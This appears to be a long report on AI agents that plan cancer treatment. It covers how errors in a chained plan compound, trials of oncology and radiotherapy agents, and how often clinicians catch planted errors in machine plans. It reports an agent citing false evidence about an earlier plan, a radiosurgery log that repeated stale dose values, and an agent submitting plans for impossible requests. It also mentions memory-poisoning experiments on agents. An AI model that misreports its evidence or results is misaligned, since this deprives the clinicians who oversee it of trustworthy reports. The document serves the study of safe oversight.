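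The patient is 65 and weighs 70 kg. The agent finds a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL from an earlier visit and calculates a creatinine clearance of 5,250 ÷ 72, or about 73 mL/min. The current creatinine is 1.6, which gives 5,250 ÷ 115.2, or about 46. For this cancer, *Cisplatin Eligibility Issues and Alternative Regimens* (Szturz, Cristina and colleagues, 2019) lists a clearance below 50 as an absolute contraindication to cisplatin and one between 50 and 60 as a relative contraindication. The agent still recommends 182 mg, which it calculated correctly from the patient's height and weight.

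Automatic input checks could easily miss the old creatinine value. *MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chains medical calculators and checks each input before using it. The agent confirms that the value is present, has the right type and unit, and is one of the permitted options. The old creatinine value passes all of these checks. The agent then compares the value with the clinical text, but 1.0 is in the text too. Only checking the date or searching for newer results would reveal that the value is out of date.

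FDA's fourth recommendation has a similar gap. It lists missing, corrupted or unexpected values as examples of what the output should flag, but a normal creatinine from last spring is none of these. Elsewhere, FDA advises that the inputs should not omit material information, which would cover the newer result. The lung disease example is a better model for the screen because it dates the measurement. If the screen showed "Creatinine 1.0, five months ago; 1.6 on Tuesday" instead of only "Creatinine 1.0", the error would be hard to miss.

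A clinician would need to see the newer result as well as a link to the source. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes experiments that planted wrong values in the stored memory of AI agents. The agents cited the tainted record in 97 per cent of the resulting wrong answers. An oncologist who followed such a citation would find that the agent had accurately quoted a wrong value.

### Checking the result, checking a step and redoing the work

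An oncologist who checks the result compares the finished plan with what a good plan looks like. She would catch a cisplatin dose of 1,820 mg, but she would miss both example errors because the plans they produce look ordinary. Checking a step means comparing its output with its source, such as an outline with the scan. Redoing the work means producing the output again without using the agent's version. Which of these she can do depends largely on what she is given to review.

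| What the oncologist sees | Missing gland tissue | Old creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| One-page summary | Hidden: 24 Gy, limit met | Hidden: kidney function adequate |
| Dose-volume histogram | Hidden | Not relevant |
| Recalculation from the agent's own data | Hidden: 24 Gy again | Hidden: 73 mL/min again |
| Input values without dates | Not relevant | Hidden: 1.0 looks normal |
| Dated values beside the newest results | Not relevant | Visible |
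| CT slices with outlines and dose | Visible on the affected slices | Not relevant |
| Full trace | Gives the outlined volume, but not the tissue outside it | Visible only if the agent's search returned both results |

The full trace is the only screen that might show both errors, and only to a reader who knows that 24 cubic centimetres is suspiciously small for this man.

Recalculation can catch an error only if it starts from a step before the error. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Retrieval-Augmented Generation LLaMA-4 109B-based System*, built a plan checker in which ordinary software compares doses with limits and a language model reports the outcome. The model's report matched the software's results exactly on every test plan, which is good evidence that it reports them faithfully. But the checker uses dose figures that depend on the contours, so it would also report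 the parotid with the faulty contour as within its limit.

Redoing the AI's work takes longer than reviewing it. In the study by Søbstad and colleagues, outlining a patient's organs by hand took a median of 55 minutes, while reviewing and correcting the AI's outlines took 17. An oncologist who redrew every outline would lose the time the software saved. Redoing the work can also create false alarms. Some of the physicists in Court and colleagues' study recreated the margins in a different planning program and flagged many correct plans, because two programs can expand the same outline slightly differently.

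### How small error rates add up

Suppose each of the seven steps is right 97 per cent of the time and errors at different steps are independent. All seven steps are then right in about 81 per cent of plans (0.97⁷), and the other 19 per cent have at least one error. If a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the flawed plans, about 8 per cent of all plans are still flawed when treatment starts. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of any agent.

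Small improvements in accuracy at each step greatly reduce the share of flawed plans. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, about 7 per cent of plans contain an error, and fewer than 3 per cent remain flawed after the same review. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that, for language models in general, a marginal gain in accuracy at each step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes.

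Errors in a real chain are unlikely to be independent. If the average step is still right 97 per cent of the time, the share of sound plans could range from 79 per cent, if no plan has more than one error, to 97 per cent, if all the errors fall on the same difficult patients. Sinha and colleagues also found that models make more mistakes once their context contains earlier ones, though models that reason before answering are less prone to this. An oncologist who finds one error in a plan therefore should not assume it is the only one.

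Accuracy also varies between steps. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning tasks, found errors concentrated on a few hard steps. If six steps were right 99.5 per cent of the time and the contouring step only 82 per cent, the average would still be 97 per cent, and about 80 per cent of plans would be sound. A single check that caught 90 per cent of contouring errors would leave fewer than 5 per cent of plans flawed, a better result than the general review achieved.

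Dependence matters most on the reviewer's side. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors could be finding 90 per cent of those visible on her screen, which are two-thirds of the total, and none of the rest. A second reviewer whose catches were independent of hers would cut the share of flawed plans from 8 per cent to 3 per cent, but one with the same screen would cut it only to about 6.5 per cent, because neither could see the remaining third of the errors.

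### Choices the plan does not mention

Some of the agent's decisions don't appear on the screen for a clinician to question. For example, correcting the creatinine value isn't enough to determine the cisplatin dose, which also depends on the agent's choice of kidney function formula and dosing guideline.

With a creatinine of 1.6, Cockcroft-Gault gives 46 mL/min, which rules cisplatin out under the 2019 recommendations. But *Guidelines for treatment of renal injury during cancer chemotherapy 2016*, from Japan, adds 0.2 to a creatinine measured by an enzymatic method before using that formula, which lowers the estimate to about 41. CKD-EPI, a newer formula that adjusts for body size, gives about 48. *Integrating International Consensus Guidelines for Anticancer Drug Dosing in Kidney Dysfunction* (Sandhu, Adattini and colleagues, 2025) reports that ADDIKD, an international guideline, uses CKD-EPI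 and recommends reducing high-dose cisplatin or using a different treatment for results between 45 and 59. It adds that some older guidance cuts the dose by 25 to 50 per cent for a clearance between 30 and 59, while other guidance advises against the drug only below 40.

The same blood test can therefore lead to no cisplatin or to a reduced dose, depending on a choice the agent may never mention. Even the formula in the worked example is open to dispute. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* reports that the American Society of Onco-Nephrology advises against Cockcroft-Gault and recommends measuring kidney function directly in borderline cases. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), which grades medical calculations stage by stage, counts it as a separate error to use Cockcroft-Gault instead of CKD-EPI for a patient with acute kidney injury. A rise from 1.0 to 1.6 could indicate such an injury.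 The oncologist may need to respond to this plan by ordering another test, but she would think of that only if she knew how close the decision was.

The parotid limit involves a similar choice. *Dose-volume predictors of post-radiation xerostomia in head and neck cancer*, a systematic review, describes an older consensus limit of 20 Gy for at least one gland or 25 Gy for both. Its evidence favours 20 Gy or less, where achievable, for the gland on the side away from the tumour. Even the reported 24 Gy would exceed that limit.

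Omissions are even harder to review. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026) classified 75 errors by agents working on real cancer cases. In 12 of them, the agent left out a relevant recommendation, so a reader would have had to notice that it was missing. In another 17, the recommendation was accurate but the justification was wrong. In those cases, reviewing the basis for the recommendation could lead a careful clinician to reject good advice.

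### What to put first

Disclosing everything, the obvious remedy, would conflict with FDA's advice to avoid information overload. A head and neck scan can have more than a hundred slices, each with several outlines, and the trace adds every search and tool call. If the maker shows it all, the clinician has to find the old creatinine result among thousands of lines.

There is a good case for checking first for evidence against the plan. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original error entered at a median of 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. The tasks were mostly general research questions, a language model did the annotation, and a sample containing only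 failures cannot show how often agents fail. Still, both worked errors fit the pattern, since they enter at steps 1 and 2, and the newer creatinine result and the scan itself contradict them.

A maker could also show how far each decision is from changing. With this patient's age and weight, clearance falls below 50 once creatinine exceeds 1.46 mg/dL. If the plan included the short line "Full dose holds only if creatinine is below 1.46," an oncologist who had seen Tuesday's result would know at once that the dose was wrong. Such lines would also show her which of the hundreds of inputs are worth rechecking.

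### Designing a plan for review

The case for review is strongest if reviewers approve the plan in stages instead of once at the end. *SHIELDA* (2025), a framework for handling failures in agent workflows, recommends validation checkpoints after critical sub-tasks. In the worked case, the agent could stop for someone to confirm the patient's data after step 1, the contours after step 2, and the prescription and limits after step 4. A pharmacist could approve the cisplatin at step 6. If the agent later changed anything a person had approved, that approval would lapse.

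Adding approvals does not by itself catch more errors. If people checked all seven steps and caught 60 per cent of the errors at each, about 8 per cent of plans would still be flawed, the same as with one review at the end. The benefit comes from answering easier questions, such as whether a line follows the edge of the gland rather than whether the whole plan is sound. If people caught 90 per cent of the errors at each step, only about 2 per cent of plans would be flawed.

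Pinning the agent's sources would settle many of the unseen choices in advance. Before using the agent, the hospital would fix the guideline edition, kidney formula, organ limits and version of each tool, and the agent could not substitute others. Specialists could then debate Cockcroft-Gault once, with time to read the literature, and the oncologist would only have to decide whether her patient was an exception. She would still need the freedom to make exceptions. Szturz, Haddad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating challenging patient factors in systemic therapy for head and neck cancer* that some patients who fall outside the strict entry criteria of drug trials can still benefit from the treatment.

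Independent recalculation would have to go back to the original data. An ordinary program could take the newest creatinine straight from the laboratory system and calculate the clearance without the agent. A second contouring program could outline the parotids again and raise an alert only if the difference pushed a dose over its limit, which should produce fewer false alarms than comparing shapes alone. This second check would not help if both contouring programs missed the same tissue, as programs trained on similar scans might.

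After their experiment, Court and colleagues and their reviewers discussed possible fixes and ranked them by likely effectiveness: default margins first, then alerts when a user changes a default, checklists, automatic verification, training and, last, warnings in the user guide. They put warnings last because users often do not read the manual. The ranking was not tested, but it fits poorly with FDA's advice on Criterion 4, which lets a maker satisfy three of the four recommendations in the labelling.

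*Development and validation of a checklist*, which concerns automatically generated radiotherapy plans, cites earlier work showing that checklists help reviewers detect errors. But a checkpoint's effectiveness depends on how carefully the reviewer looks. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* reports that, in a test of automated planning software, missing CT slices went unnoticed during contour approval.

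Staged review also has a commercial drawback, because the maker would no longer be selling one finished plan for one doctor to approve. Clinicians would again have to spend the 17 minutes checking organ contours, plus time checking the tumour outline, the patient's data and the drug dose, and several people would have to be available at the right moments.

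## Trials of agents that plan treatment

Researchers have measured how well agents carry out parts of the chain in the worked case. Some agents interpreted scans and looked up guidelines, while others ran a radiotherapy plan optimiser. None went from a patient's raw record to a plan for both radiation and drugs. The trials therefore provide more evidence about errors within a step than about errors that pass from one step to the next.

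### An oncology agent and 20 invented patients

In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (2025), Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues gave GPT-4 an unusually wide range of tools. It could use a vision model to describe scans, a program called MedSAM to outline tumours, and other models to predict genetic changes from microscope images. It also had a calculator, web and literature search, and OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations and the drugs that target them. The researchers wrote 20 fictional cases, mostly of digestive cancers, and attached real images.

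The agent worked in two stages, first choosing and running tools, sometimes using one result as the input to the next. For one patient, it used MedSAM to outline a tumour on images from two dates, then divided one area by the other and found that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14. In the second stage, it split the question into as many as 12 smaller ones, searched about 6,800 medical documents for passages on each, and wrote an answer with citations. Four clinicians scored the results.

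| What the clinicians scored | Result |
|---|---|
| Required tool calls that the agent made successfully | 56 of 64 (87.5%) |
| Correct statements | 223 of 245 (91.0%) |
| Incorrect but harmless statements | 16 of 245 |
| Potentially harmful statements | 6 of 245 |
| Citations that supported the statement | 194 of 257 (75.5%) |
| Citations unrelated to the statement | 59 of 257 |
| Citations that contradicted the statement | 4 of 257 |
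| Expected treatments and tests that the answers included | 95 of 109 (87.2%), against 30.3% for GPT-4 without tools |

The paper's abstract describes the 91 per cent as the share of "cases" with correct conclusions, but the clinicians scored short statements, about 12 per patient. They judged 22 statements wrong or harmful, an average of more than one per patient. An oncologist approving a whole plan would want to know the share of patients whose whole answer was sound, which could therefore be far below 91 per cent.

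The agent identified its sources, as FDA advises for independent review, and returned the original passages, but nearly a quarter of the citations led to text unrelated to the statement. The eight missed tool calls would be harder for a reviewer to notice, because a tool the agent never called leaves no result in the trace.

The trial also made the imaging easier than it would be in a clinic. A radiologist picked most of the slices, and when the agent had to measure a tumour, the case description included its location. The researchers had no expert outlines to compare with MedSAM's, so they judged whether the agent drew the right conclusion about the course of the disease. A poor outline could pass that test if the tumour had clearly grown. The researchers ran each case once, but when GPT-4 refused to discuss a case, they discarded the run and started again.

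### Later work on records, calculations and guidelines

The review *Precision oncology* calls this trial the only direct evidence for oncology agents that plan and carry out their own steps. Another review, *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, says the trial shows technical feasibility but not clinical effectiveness. That seems right, since the trial used 20 invented patients. Several other studies test a narrower ability, sometimes on many more people.

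Agents look fairly reliable at reading the record, the first step in the worked case. Ding and colleagues describe RadOnc-GPT, an agent based on GPT-4o that extracted treatment plans from hospital systems with 99.4 per cent accuracy. It then searched the records of 895 patients for cancer recurrence and for bone death after radiation. Its accuracy was about 95 to 96 per cent after experts settled the disagreements between the agent and the hospital's registry. Most of these disagreements came from mistakes in the registry, so a hospital that tested such an agent against its own unchecked data would underestimate the agent's accuracy.

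How accurately an agent calculates depends heavily on its tools. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* reports a test in which purpose-built calculators cut wrong answers from 64 to 4.8 per cent for GPT-based agents, and from 88 to 16 per cent for agents based on the open model LLaMA. The review also covers AgentMD, which extracts risk calculators from the medical literature and got the computing logic right 87.6 per cent of the time. The errors that remain in both cases are a further reason for a hospital to fix its cisplatin formula in advance.

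The evidence on guideline agents is more mixed. The study of breast cancer agents that classified 75 errors found omissions and faulty justifications as well as wrong advice. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* describes a liver cancer system that more closely resembles a chained plan. The system predicts seven features of the tumour from an MRI scan and combines these predictions with language models that recommend treatment from guidelines. In a blinded evaluation of 105 past cases, experts gave the highest scores to the version using DeepSeek-R1. But the imaging stage correctly identified whether the cancer had invaded small blood vessels only 89 per cent of the time. About one patient in nine would therefore enter the treatment stage with a wrong value for that feature, however well the language model applied the guideline.

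Agents that call segmentation tools also exist outside radiotherapy planning. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* describes an agent by Erdur and colleagues that runs existing programs to prepare brain scans, outline tumours and track tumour volume over time. The agent uses a language model with no extra training.

### How the optimisation loop works

Most radiotherapy agents automate a routine that human planners already follow. The planner reads the dose figures for the latest plan, compares them with the clinical goals, changes the optimiser's objectives and runs the optimiser again. This repeats until the plan meets every goal or the planner runs out of time or ideas. In these agents, a language model chooses the changes and conventional software calculates the dose.

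An objective is a penalty that the optimiser tries to make small. Nusrat and Thind (2026), in *OpenGray*, use this one for a maximum dose:

penalty = (weight ÷ number of points) × sum of (dose − limit)², counting only points above the limit

Suppose an organ has four points, which receive 20, 24, 30 and 34 Gy, and the limit is 26 Gy with a weight of 1. Two points exceed the limit, by 4 and 8 Gy, so the penalty is (16 + 64) ÷ 4 = 20. To protect the organ better, the agent can double the weight, which raises the penalty to 40, or lower the limit to 22 Gy, which raises it to 53. Either change makes the optimiser more likely to spare the organ even if that worsens another part of the plan, such as the dose to the edge of the tumour.

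The penalty shrinks quickly as the dose approaches the limit, so planners often set the limit below the dose they want. The number in the objective is therefore not a clinical goal. An oncologist who found a 58 Gy limit for the jaw in a trace might think the agent had misread her 70 Gy limit, when it had set the lower number only to make the optimiser reduce the dose further.

### Agents that run the loop

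That example comes from a Duke University trial reported in *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4.1 used Eclipse, a widely used commercial planning system, to plan treatment for 20 past head and neck patients. For one patient, the agent lowered the jaw objective to 58 Gy, but the dose stayed near 70 Gy while the penalty rose. The agent concluded that further sparing might reduce tumour coverage, and relaxed the objective.

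The researchers compared the agent's plans with those that dosimetrists had made and oncologists had approved. They also tested the agent without guidance on each setting's usual range and effect on the dose.

| Average across 20 patients, in Gy | Clinical plans | Agent with guidance | Agent without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest dose anywhere | 76.2 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| Spinal cord plus 5 mm, maximum | 44.9 | 44.5 | 48.9 |
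| Brainstem, maximum | 22.1 | 24.6 | 27.6 |
| Left parotid, median | 22.7 | 19.2 | 23.2 |
| Pharynx, median | 47.5 | 39.9 | 49.2 |

With guidance, the agent matched or beat the clinical plans on most measures, and it planned the example case in less than five minutes. Without guidance, the average maximum dose around the spinal cord rose by more than 4 Gy. The prompt is therefore part of the product, and validation results for one version of the prompt may not hold for another.

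The comparison with human planners is harder to interpret than it looks in the table, because physicians sometimes gave no numerical limit for a parotid that overlapped the target heavily, and the planners concentrated on other organs. The agent spared the parotid anyway, so its figures for the gland look better. The study did not ask clinicians to rate the new plans, so it is unclear whether the physicians would have preferred that trade-off.

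Every patient in the Duke trial had the same prescription, and the agent received finished contours and the physician's dose objectives for each organ. It therefore performed step 5 of the worked case but none of the steps that produce those inputs. If a contour had left out part of the parotid, the agent and the human planner would both have worked from the same error, and comparing their plans would not have revealed it.

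*An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* summarises several similar loops that other research groups have built for other parts of the body. DOLA, an agent for prostate cancer, combines the open model Llama 3.1 with retrieval and reinforcement learning. In a study of cervical cancer, Wei and colleagues had a language model adjust the optimiser's settings. They used feedback from medical physicists to improve the model's decisions, so the study's results reflect the physicists' help as well as the model's ability.

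### Evidence from earlier plans

The proton system adds a reason for each change. A separate program first makes five plans for a patient. When a physician asks for an improvement, the planning agent compares the settings and doses in the current plan with those in the patient's other plans, and picks a plan closer to what the physician wants. It then proposes new settings and asks the user to confirm them before the optimiser runs.

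The researchers wrote 50 requests for 21 patients. They trained a model called Qwen3-14B on 42 of the requests and compared it with the original model on the other eight, which covered five patients. One request was to protect several structures, including the left optic nerve, without losing tumour coverage. The trained model cut the near-maximum dose to the nerve from 54.6 to 49.1 Gy, while the share of the main target receiving the full dose fell only from 94.2 to 93.6 per cent. The original model barely changed the nerve dose and reduced that share to 85.2 per cent.

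The untrained model also cited false evidence. It wrote that an earlier plan had protected the optic nerve by doubling the objective's weight to 2.0, but that plan had used a much lower dose limit and left the weight at 1.0. The explanation named a real plan and quoted the correct final dose. A physician could have discovered the error only by opening the earlier plan's settings.

The trained model quoted the settings correctly, but part of its reasoning was hard to check. It set the new limit at 48.492 Gy by adding 80 per cent of the old limit to 20 per cent of the earlier plan's limit. Its output gave a reason for keeping the change small but none for using 20 per cent. The evidence also comes only from other plans for the same patient, so it can support a claim that a setting will lower the dose to a nerve, but not the choice of that nerve's limit.

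The retrieval-based plan evaluator by Cui, Wang and colleagues instead uses similar earlier plans to score a finished plan. According to Ding and colleagues, the researchers built it on 614 plans for four parts of the body, and its scores were typically within two percentile points of the correct value. The tests checked the evaluator against its own software modules, but did not check whether a plan with a high score was the right one for the patient.

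### A contest with conventional search

Ordinary programs can also adjust weights and rerun an optimiser, so showing what a language model adds requires comparing it with them. *RadOncGym* (Miao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 60 head and neck patients. Each patient had ten dose distributions predicted by other AI models, which made 600 test problems. The task was to choose 12 weights so that the optimiser would turn the predicted dose into a deliverable plan with as few breaches of ten clinical limits as possible.

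A full optimisation takes several minutes, so the researchers also supplied a fast program that estimates how good a set of weights will be. Each method had 16 turns and could run the full optimiser three times. GPT-5.6 Sol reduced the average breach by 0.61 Gy compared with leaving all the weights equal. The reduction was 0.49 Gy for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.41 Gy for the open model Qwen3.6-27B and 0.23 Gy for the best conventional search method. With 16 full runs, that search method reached 0.65 Gy but took more than four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the agent's main advantage here is speed.

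Despite these averages, GPT-5.6 Sol's plans met every applicable limit in only 20.5 per cent of the problems, and the largest remaining breach averaged 6.65 Gy. The original expert plans met every limit in 15.0 per cent, but their planners had not been working to this score. GPT-5.6 Sol's plans also come from a research model of the treatment machine and would need recalculation and quality checks before a clinic could use them.

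A full trace can mislead a clinician, as the agent's weights show. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with a lower weight for the spinal cord in 74 per cent of the problems and for the brainstem in 88 per cent. The agent could have been neglecting two organs where damage can be catastrophic, or those limits may simply have been easy to meet, leaving it room to prioritise other goals. The clinician would have to look at the resulting doses to tell which.

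Miao and colleagues also varied whether a second model call criticised the agent's proposals and how the agent remembered earlier attempts. One of the memory methods came from DOLA. None of the nine combinations was clearly best, and adding the critic to the DOLA-style memory produced no reliable gain. A maker therefore could not assume that having an agent check its own work improves the plans.

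### Requests that no plan can satisfy

Nusrat and Thind tested whether an agent would recognise a request it should refuse, which good dose figures don't show. They planted flaws in requests for 30 head and neck patients, where the correct response was to stop and ask for human review. For comparison, they included difficult requests they knew were achievable because they had already found a plan that met every goal.

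In one system, GPT-5.6 Terra read the request once and either stopped or passed it to an ordinary planning script. In a second, the model ran the whole loop itself. A third used the script with hand-written arithmetic checks and no language model.

| Correct decisions | Script with checks | Model reads request, script plans | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for an organ that has no contour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
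| Two stated limits that conflict | 100% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Limits that conflict because of the anatomy | 90% | 50% | 25% |
| Difficult but achievable request | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall score | 99.2% | 95.4% | 92.1% |

Detecting the anatomical conflicts required some counting, using information in the case summary. In one patient, 631 small blocks of tissue, called voxels, belonged to both the target and the jawbone. The target's goal allowed at most 286 voxels to receive less than 53.2 Gy, and the jawbone's allowed at most 3 to receive more than 47.7 Gy. Together, those allowances could exempt at most 289 of the shared voxels, so the other 342 would have to receive both at least 53.2 Gy and at most 47.7 Gy, which is impossible. The full agent stopped in one run and submitted a plan in the other.

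Such disagreement was common on these requests. Of the ten patients with anatomical conflicts, the full agent's two runs disagreed for five and reached the same wrong decision for the other five. On the other scored requests, repeat runs almost always agreed. A maker that measured consistency on ordinary cases could therefore miss the requests on which its agent was unstable.

The instructions may explain some of the failures, because they allowed the model to call a request impossible only after demonstrating the conflict. Otherwise, it had to make a plan and list any unmet goals. The sample of ten patients is also small. During development, the version that read each request once had stopped in all 25 attempts on five other patients, so the 50 per cent result on new patients is a reason for caution about relying on a developer's own test cases. The hand-written checks did best, but they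 cover only conflicts that someone has anticipated.

The problem was hard to see in the overall score because the anatomical conflicts made up only 9 per cent of it. A simple script that detected neither kind of conflict still scored 60 per cent.

For the achievable requests, the full agent submitted a plan every time, which counted as correct, but 12 of its 50 plans missed a goal that the stored plan had met. In one run, the dose reaching 99 per cent of the main target was 56.75 Gy instead of the required 66.5 Gy. The agent listed the unmet goals in its submission, as it did when it submitted plans for impossible requests. An oncologist reading either list would learn that the plan had missed a goal, but not whether to change the request or tell the agent to try again.

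### Logs from a radiosurgery agent

Nusrat and Thind also examined logs from SAGE, an agent that plans radiosurgery, which delivers a high dose of radiation to a small target in one or a few sessions. *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning* (Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues, 2025) describes how SAGE makes up to ten attempts at a plan, stopping early if it meets every goal. A human reviewer then accepts the plan or sends it back for refinement. The designers intended the model's written reasoning both to improve its planning and to serve as an auditable log.

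The audit covered 39 runs for 31 patients between July and September 2026. SAGE met every goal in 35 runs, usually after one dose calculation. In the other four, the same goal failed at every attempt. In one of these runs, the plan never delivered the full dose to more than about 82 per cent of the target, against a goal of 95 per cent. The agent named the failing goals correctly in all 88 of its replies, but its designers had given it no way to stop and ask for help.

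In one run, SAGE's instructions did require it to write a warning if a goal still failed after four attempts, but it never wrote one. The software showed the model only its last three attempts and did not number them, so at attempt seven the model counted three and concluded that the warning was not yet due. That reasoning was consistent with what the model had been shown, so a reviewer could not have found the cause without also knowing that the software had left out the earlier attempts.

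In another run, the model shortened its list of seven objectives with an ellipsis, and only the first reached the planning system. The optimiser could not run, so the log repeated the dose values from attempt eight for attempts nine and ten. Someone checking the last row would have seen plausible numbers from an earlier plan.

### What the trials held fixed

The trials share several gaps that matter for a chained plan.

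| Agent or test | Fixed in advance | Planted errors | What people examined | Repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncology agent | Image slices, tumour locations | Conflicting mutation data in two cases | Tool calls, statements, citations | One run per case for the main results |
| Duke head and neck agent | Contours, prescription, physician's objectives | None | Dose figures, one planning log | None reported |
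| Proton planner | Targets, prescriptions, beams | None | Dose figures, sample explanations | None reported |
| RadOncGym | Contours, beams, predicted doses | None | Computed scores, sample plans | One fixed random seed |
| OpenGray | Contours, prescriptions, beams | Yes | Decisions, doses, a sample of 60 responses | Two per request |
| SAGE logs | Target, prescription, goals | None | Complete logs, afterwards | Not tested |

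In all five radiotherapy tests, the agent received the contours and prescription, although the proton planner has a function for changing the prescription. This is sensible for comparing optimisers, because any difference in the plans then comes from the optimisation. But it also means the results cannot be multiplied together to estimate how often a full chain of steps would be right.

Planted errors were rare outside OpenGray. In the two oncology cases with conflicting mutation data, the agent pointed out the conflict and recommended another genetic test, which is encouraging, but it had been given both versions of the data. The old creatinine result in the worked case would be a harder test, because the agent would first have to look for a newer result.

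The samples are also too small to rule out uncommon but serious errors. If an agent planned treatment for 20 patients without a serious error, its true rate of such errors could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. To show a rate below 1 per cent, the agent would need to produce 299 consecutive plans without a serious error. RadOncGym has 600 problems, but they involve only 60 patients, and its scoring could not detect a wrong contour or prescription.

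None of the six tests followed patients through treatment with an agent's plan. The SAGE audit comes closest to clinical use, but it examined planning records after the event. A prospective trial could begin without exposing anyone to extra risk if the agent worked from the live record and scan while the usual team planned the treatment independently. The researchers could then compare the two plans step by step, count how many of the agent's plans had any serious error, and rerun the agent on some patients to see whether it produced the same plan.

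## Experiments on clinicians who review machine advice

An agent that makes mistakes could still be safe if the oncologist who approves its plans catches those mistakes. Criterion 4 assumes that a clinician who can review the basis for a recommendation has a fair chance of catching errors in it. Researchers have tested similar assumptions by planting errors in plans, outlines and written advice, then counting how many errors qualified people notice. In most tests of radiotherapy plan review, reviewers caught about 40 to 70 per cent of errors, and the rate varied widely by type of error.

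### How many errors plan reviewers catch

A medical physicist normally checks each radiotherapy plan before treatment starts. Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, studied serious near misses that one institution recorded over three years. In 125 of them, an error that a physicist could have detected reached this check. The physicists caught 47, or 38 per cent.

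In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, the same group (Gopan, Smith and colleagues, 2018) then put 17 errors into six mock treatment charts and asked eight physicists to review them as usual. The physicists caught the errors in 67 per cent of 113 chances. People may look harder in an exercise than on a working day, which would make this figure too high. The earlier figure of 38 per cent could be too low if physicists often corrected an error on the spot without reporting it.

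Doctors also review treatment plans, often at weekly meetings called chart rounds. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) inserted flawed plans into these meetings at random. The doctors detected 55 per cent of the plans with clinically significant problems.

Detection rates varied widely between errors. In the mock charts, physicists noticed 92 per cent of the time that the planned dose differed from the prescribed dose, which they could see by comparing two numbers. None of the few physicists who reviewed a plan based on the wrong CT scan noticed the error. Because there were so few, the true detection rate for that error could be as high as 39 per cent, which is still far below 92 per cent. A plan based on the wrong scan can be consistent in every later detail, much like a cisplatin dose that an agent calculates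 correctly from an old blood test.

A radiotherapy department uses several checks, including a physics review, reviews by the physician and the radiation therapists, and a measurement of the dose the machine delivers. *Development and validation of a checklist* cites an estimate by Ford and colleagues that the physics review alone catches 63 per cent of errors and all the checks together catch 97 per cent. That combined rate is the best argument for tolerating an imperfect reviewer. The argument is weaker for errors that enter early, because a machine that delivers the planned dose will pass the measurement even if the plan spares only part of a gland.

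### Plans that software made from start to finish

Three studies from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas come closer to the worked case. All used the Radiation Planning Assistant, a system that contours a scan and produces a plan with little human help.

In *Development and validation of a checklist*, eight physicists each reviewed ten automatic plans, five of which contained an error. Two weeks later, they reviewed ten more with a checklist. A second group of 14 trainee physicists used either a shorter checklist or none.

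| Study | Reviewers | Errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopan and colleagues, 2016 | Physicists in routine work | 125 recorded near misses | 38% |
| Gopan and colleagues, 2018 | 8 physicists | 17 errors in mock charts | 67% |
| Talcott and colleagues | Doctors at chart rounds | Flawed plans | 55% |
| *Development and validation of a checklist* | 8 physicists | 5 in each set of 10 automatic plans | 68%, or 88% with a checklist |
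| *Development and validation of a checklist* | 14 trainee physicists | 5 in 10 automatic plans | 53%, or 70% with a checklist |
| Court and colleagues | 5 physicists | 2 automatic plans with a wrong prescription | 80% |

The checklist probably helped, although the physicists always used it second, after practising on the first ten plans. The trainees' improvement could have been chance. None of the trainees without a checklist noticed that target coverage did not match the intended prescription, and only one of the six with a checklist did. Half the experienced physicists found this error unaided, and all found it with the checklist.

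In the experiment by Court and colleagues, five physicists reviewed 20 prostate plans, some of which had errors that entered at the start. Two plans had the wrong prescription and four had the wrong margin around the target, and one plan had both errors. The physicists could compare the plans with the clinic's standard doses and margins, but they didn't have the request form that contained the mistakes.

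The five physicists did well on prescriptions and never flagged a correct one. Two of them did not comment on margins. The other three each flagged all four wrong margins, but they also flagged 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 correct ones, so only 12 of their 43 flags were right. A clinic that received so many false flags might soon stop acting on them.

For half the plans, the software also put "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" in the target's name, but this made no difference. The reviewers apparently did not expect to find margin information there, and the researchers chose not to point it out. A maker that printed such a label could reasonably say it had disclosed the departure from standard practice, yet the physicists who ignored margins without the label also ignored them with it. All five reviewers worked at one institution and the test had few errors, so the percentages are rough.

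### Correcting an outline or drawing it afresh

A contour is easier to inspect than a margin because the reviewer can see it on the scan, but the reviewer may still not fully correct it. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) asked 13 physicians at a German hospital to correct the outlines of bladder cancer targets. The bladder changes shape between scans, so in online adaptive radiotherapy, software carries the outline from an earlier scan to a new one and a doctor adjusts it.

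The physicians saw both scans side by side, with the correct outline on the earlier one, and had an average of ten minutes per case. They did not know which of three methods had produced the new outline. The researchers measured 13 short stretches where two methods differed by more than 5 mm and nearby landmarks, such as bone, showed the true position.

The physicians did not fully correct the outlines, so the starting point affected the result. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the stretch of outline that started further from the correct position also ended further from it. On average, about 70 per cent of the original error remained, so an edge that began 10 mm out of place would still be about 7 mm out. The best physician left 43 per cent of the error, and the worst removed none of it.

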